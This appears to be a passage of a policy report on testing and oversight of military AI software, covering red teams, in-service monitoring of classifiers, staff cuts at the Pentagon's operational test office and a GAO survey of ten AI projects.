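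A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers some of these steps. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets. For AI-enabled capabilities, officials must check performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. The rules are sensible, though Harper mentions no required error rate.

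### Red teams and records from service

The best available way to test a system against an adapting opponent is to use an independent red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. A radar scripted to change frequency five minutes into the test is not a substitute. The red team needs realistic equipment, freedom to choose its own methods, and a chance to see the results and try again.

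In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot to detect approaching people, using US Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. No statistical analysis of the first six days would have predicted this result.

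A red team's result is hard to express as a failure rate because the team is deliberately looking for failures. Testers can instead report how long the team took to find the first serious failure and what equipment it used. Finding nothing in two weeks is encouraging, but an enemy may have years and more radars. Other weaknesses can also remain after the developer fixes those the team found, as repeated attacks on KataGo showed. After the repair, the developer should hire a new team, or at least give the old one time to look for a different weakness.

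Monitoring in service provides evidence that testing cannot. The aircraft records each signal, the label it assigned, its confidence and what it did. Analysts on the ground compare these records with other intelligence, look for signals that the classifier increasingly labels with low confidence, and withdraw the software if its errors exceed a preset limit. If the classifier reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time, analysts can discover this by checking a few dozen cases.

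However, they can check only the cases where they later learn the correct answer, and an aircraft that misidentified a missile radar may be lost along with its records. Sending the most important records over the data link during the flight would save some of this evidence, if the link works. Peacetime records also contain few wartime radar modes, however long the software has been in service.

### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

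All these methods depend on someone with the time and knowledge to question the results. In the Pentagon, that is mainly the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them.

Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff in May 2025. Its civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, then recovered to 45 by that September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. The number had been between 237 and 266 since 2021. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per civilian position before the cut to almost four in September.

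Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the shorter list does not by itself mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny. Others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Defense News does not say how many left for each reason.

The loss of expertise is the more worrying finding for electronic warfare. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both, and pointed to specific gaps in electronic warfare. An evaluator who doesn't know the field could easily accept a test in which the "adaptive" enemy radar followed a script. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and it has less of the secure workspace it needs for classified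 programmes. As of February 2026, its list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding.

The staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but Defense News notes that GAO identified no fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider, among other things, whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes.

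The Defense Department sent GAO only technical comments on the draft and did not immediately answer questions from Breaking Defense. Hegseth's May 2025 memo explained the cuts, saying that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that removing them would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he argued more generally, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That makes sense when a weapon's faults are known and troops need it anyway, but if nobody has looked for the faults, fielding it early passes the risk on to the troops.

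Lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 12 August asking what risk the department was accepting in electronic warfare and whether the office lacked experts in it. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren also says that by 31 July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports used to let outsiders see what independent testers thought of a weapon.

### Ten AI projects

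GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department applies its principles for responsible AI. The principles come from a 2021 memo and call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

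Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed*. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment and three didn't know whether there would be any.

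The six officials who had identified risks may well be in a better position than the other four, because every system of this kind has risks and the six had at least looked for them. Some projects were at an early stage, when a missing monitoring plan is less serious. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that its ten cases can't show how common the problems are. The survey asked officials about their own projects, and GAO did not test any of the software.

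The office responsible for promoting the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

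GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. However, officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would do so and received no answer.
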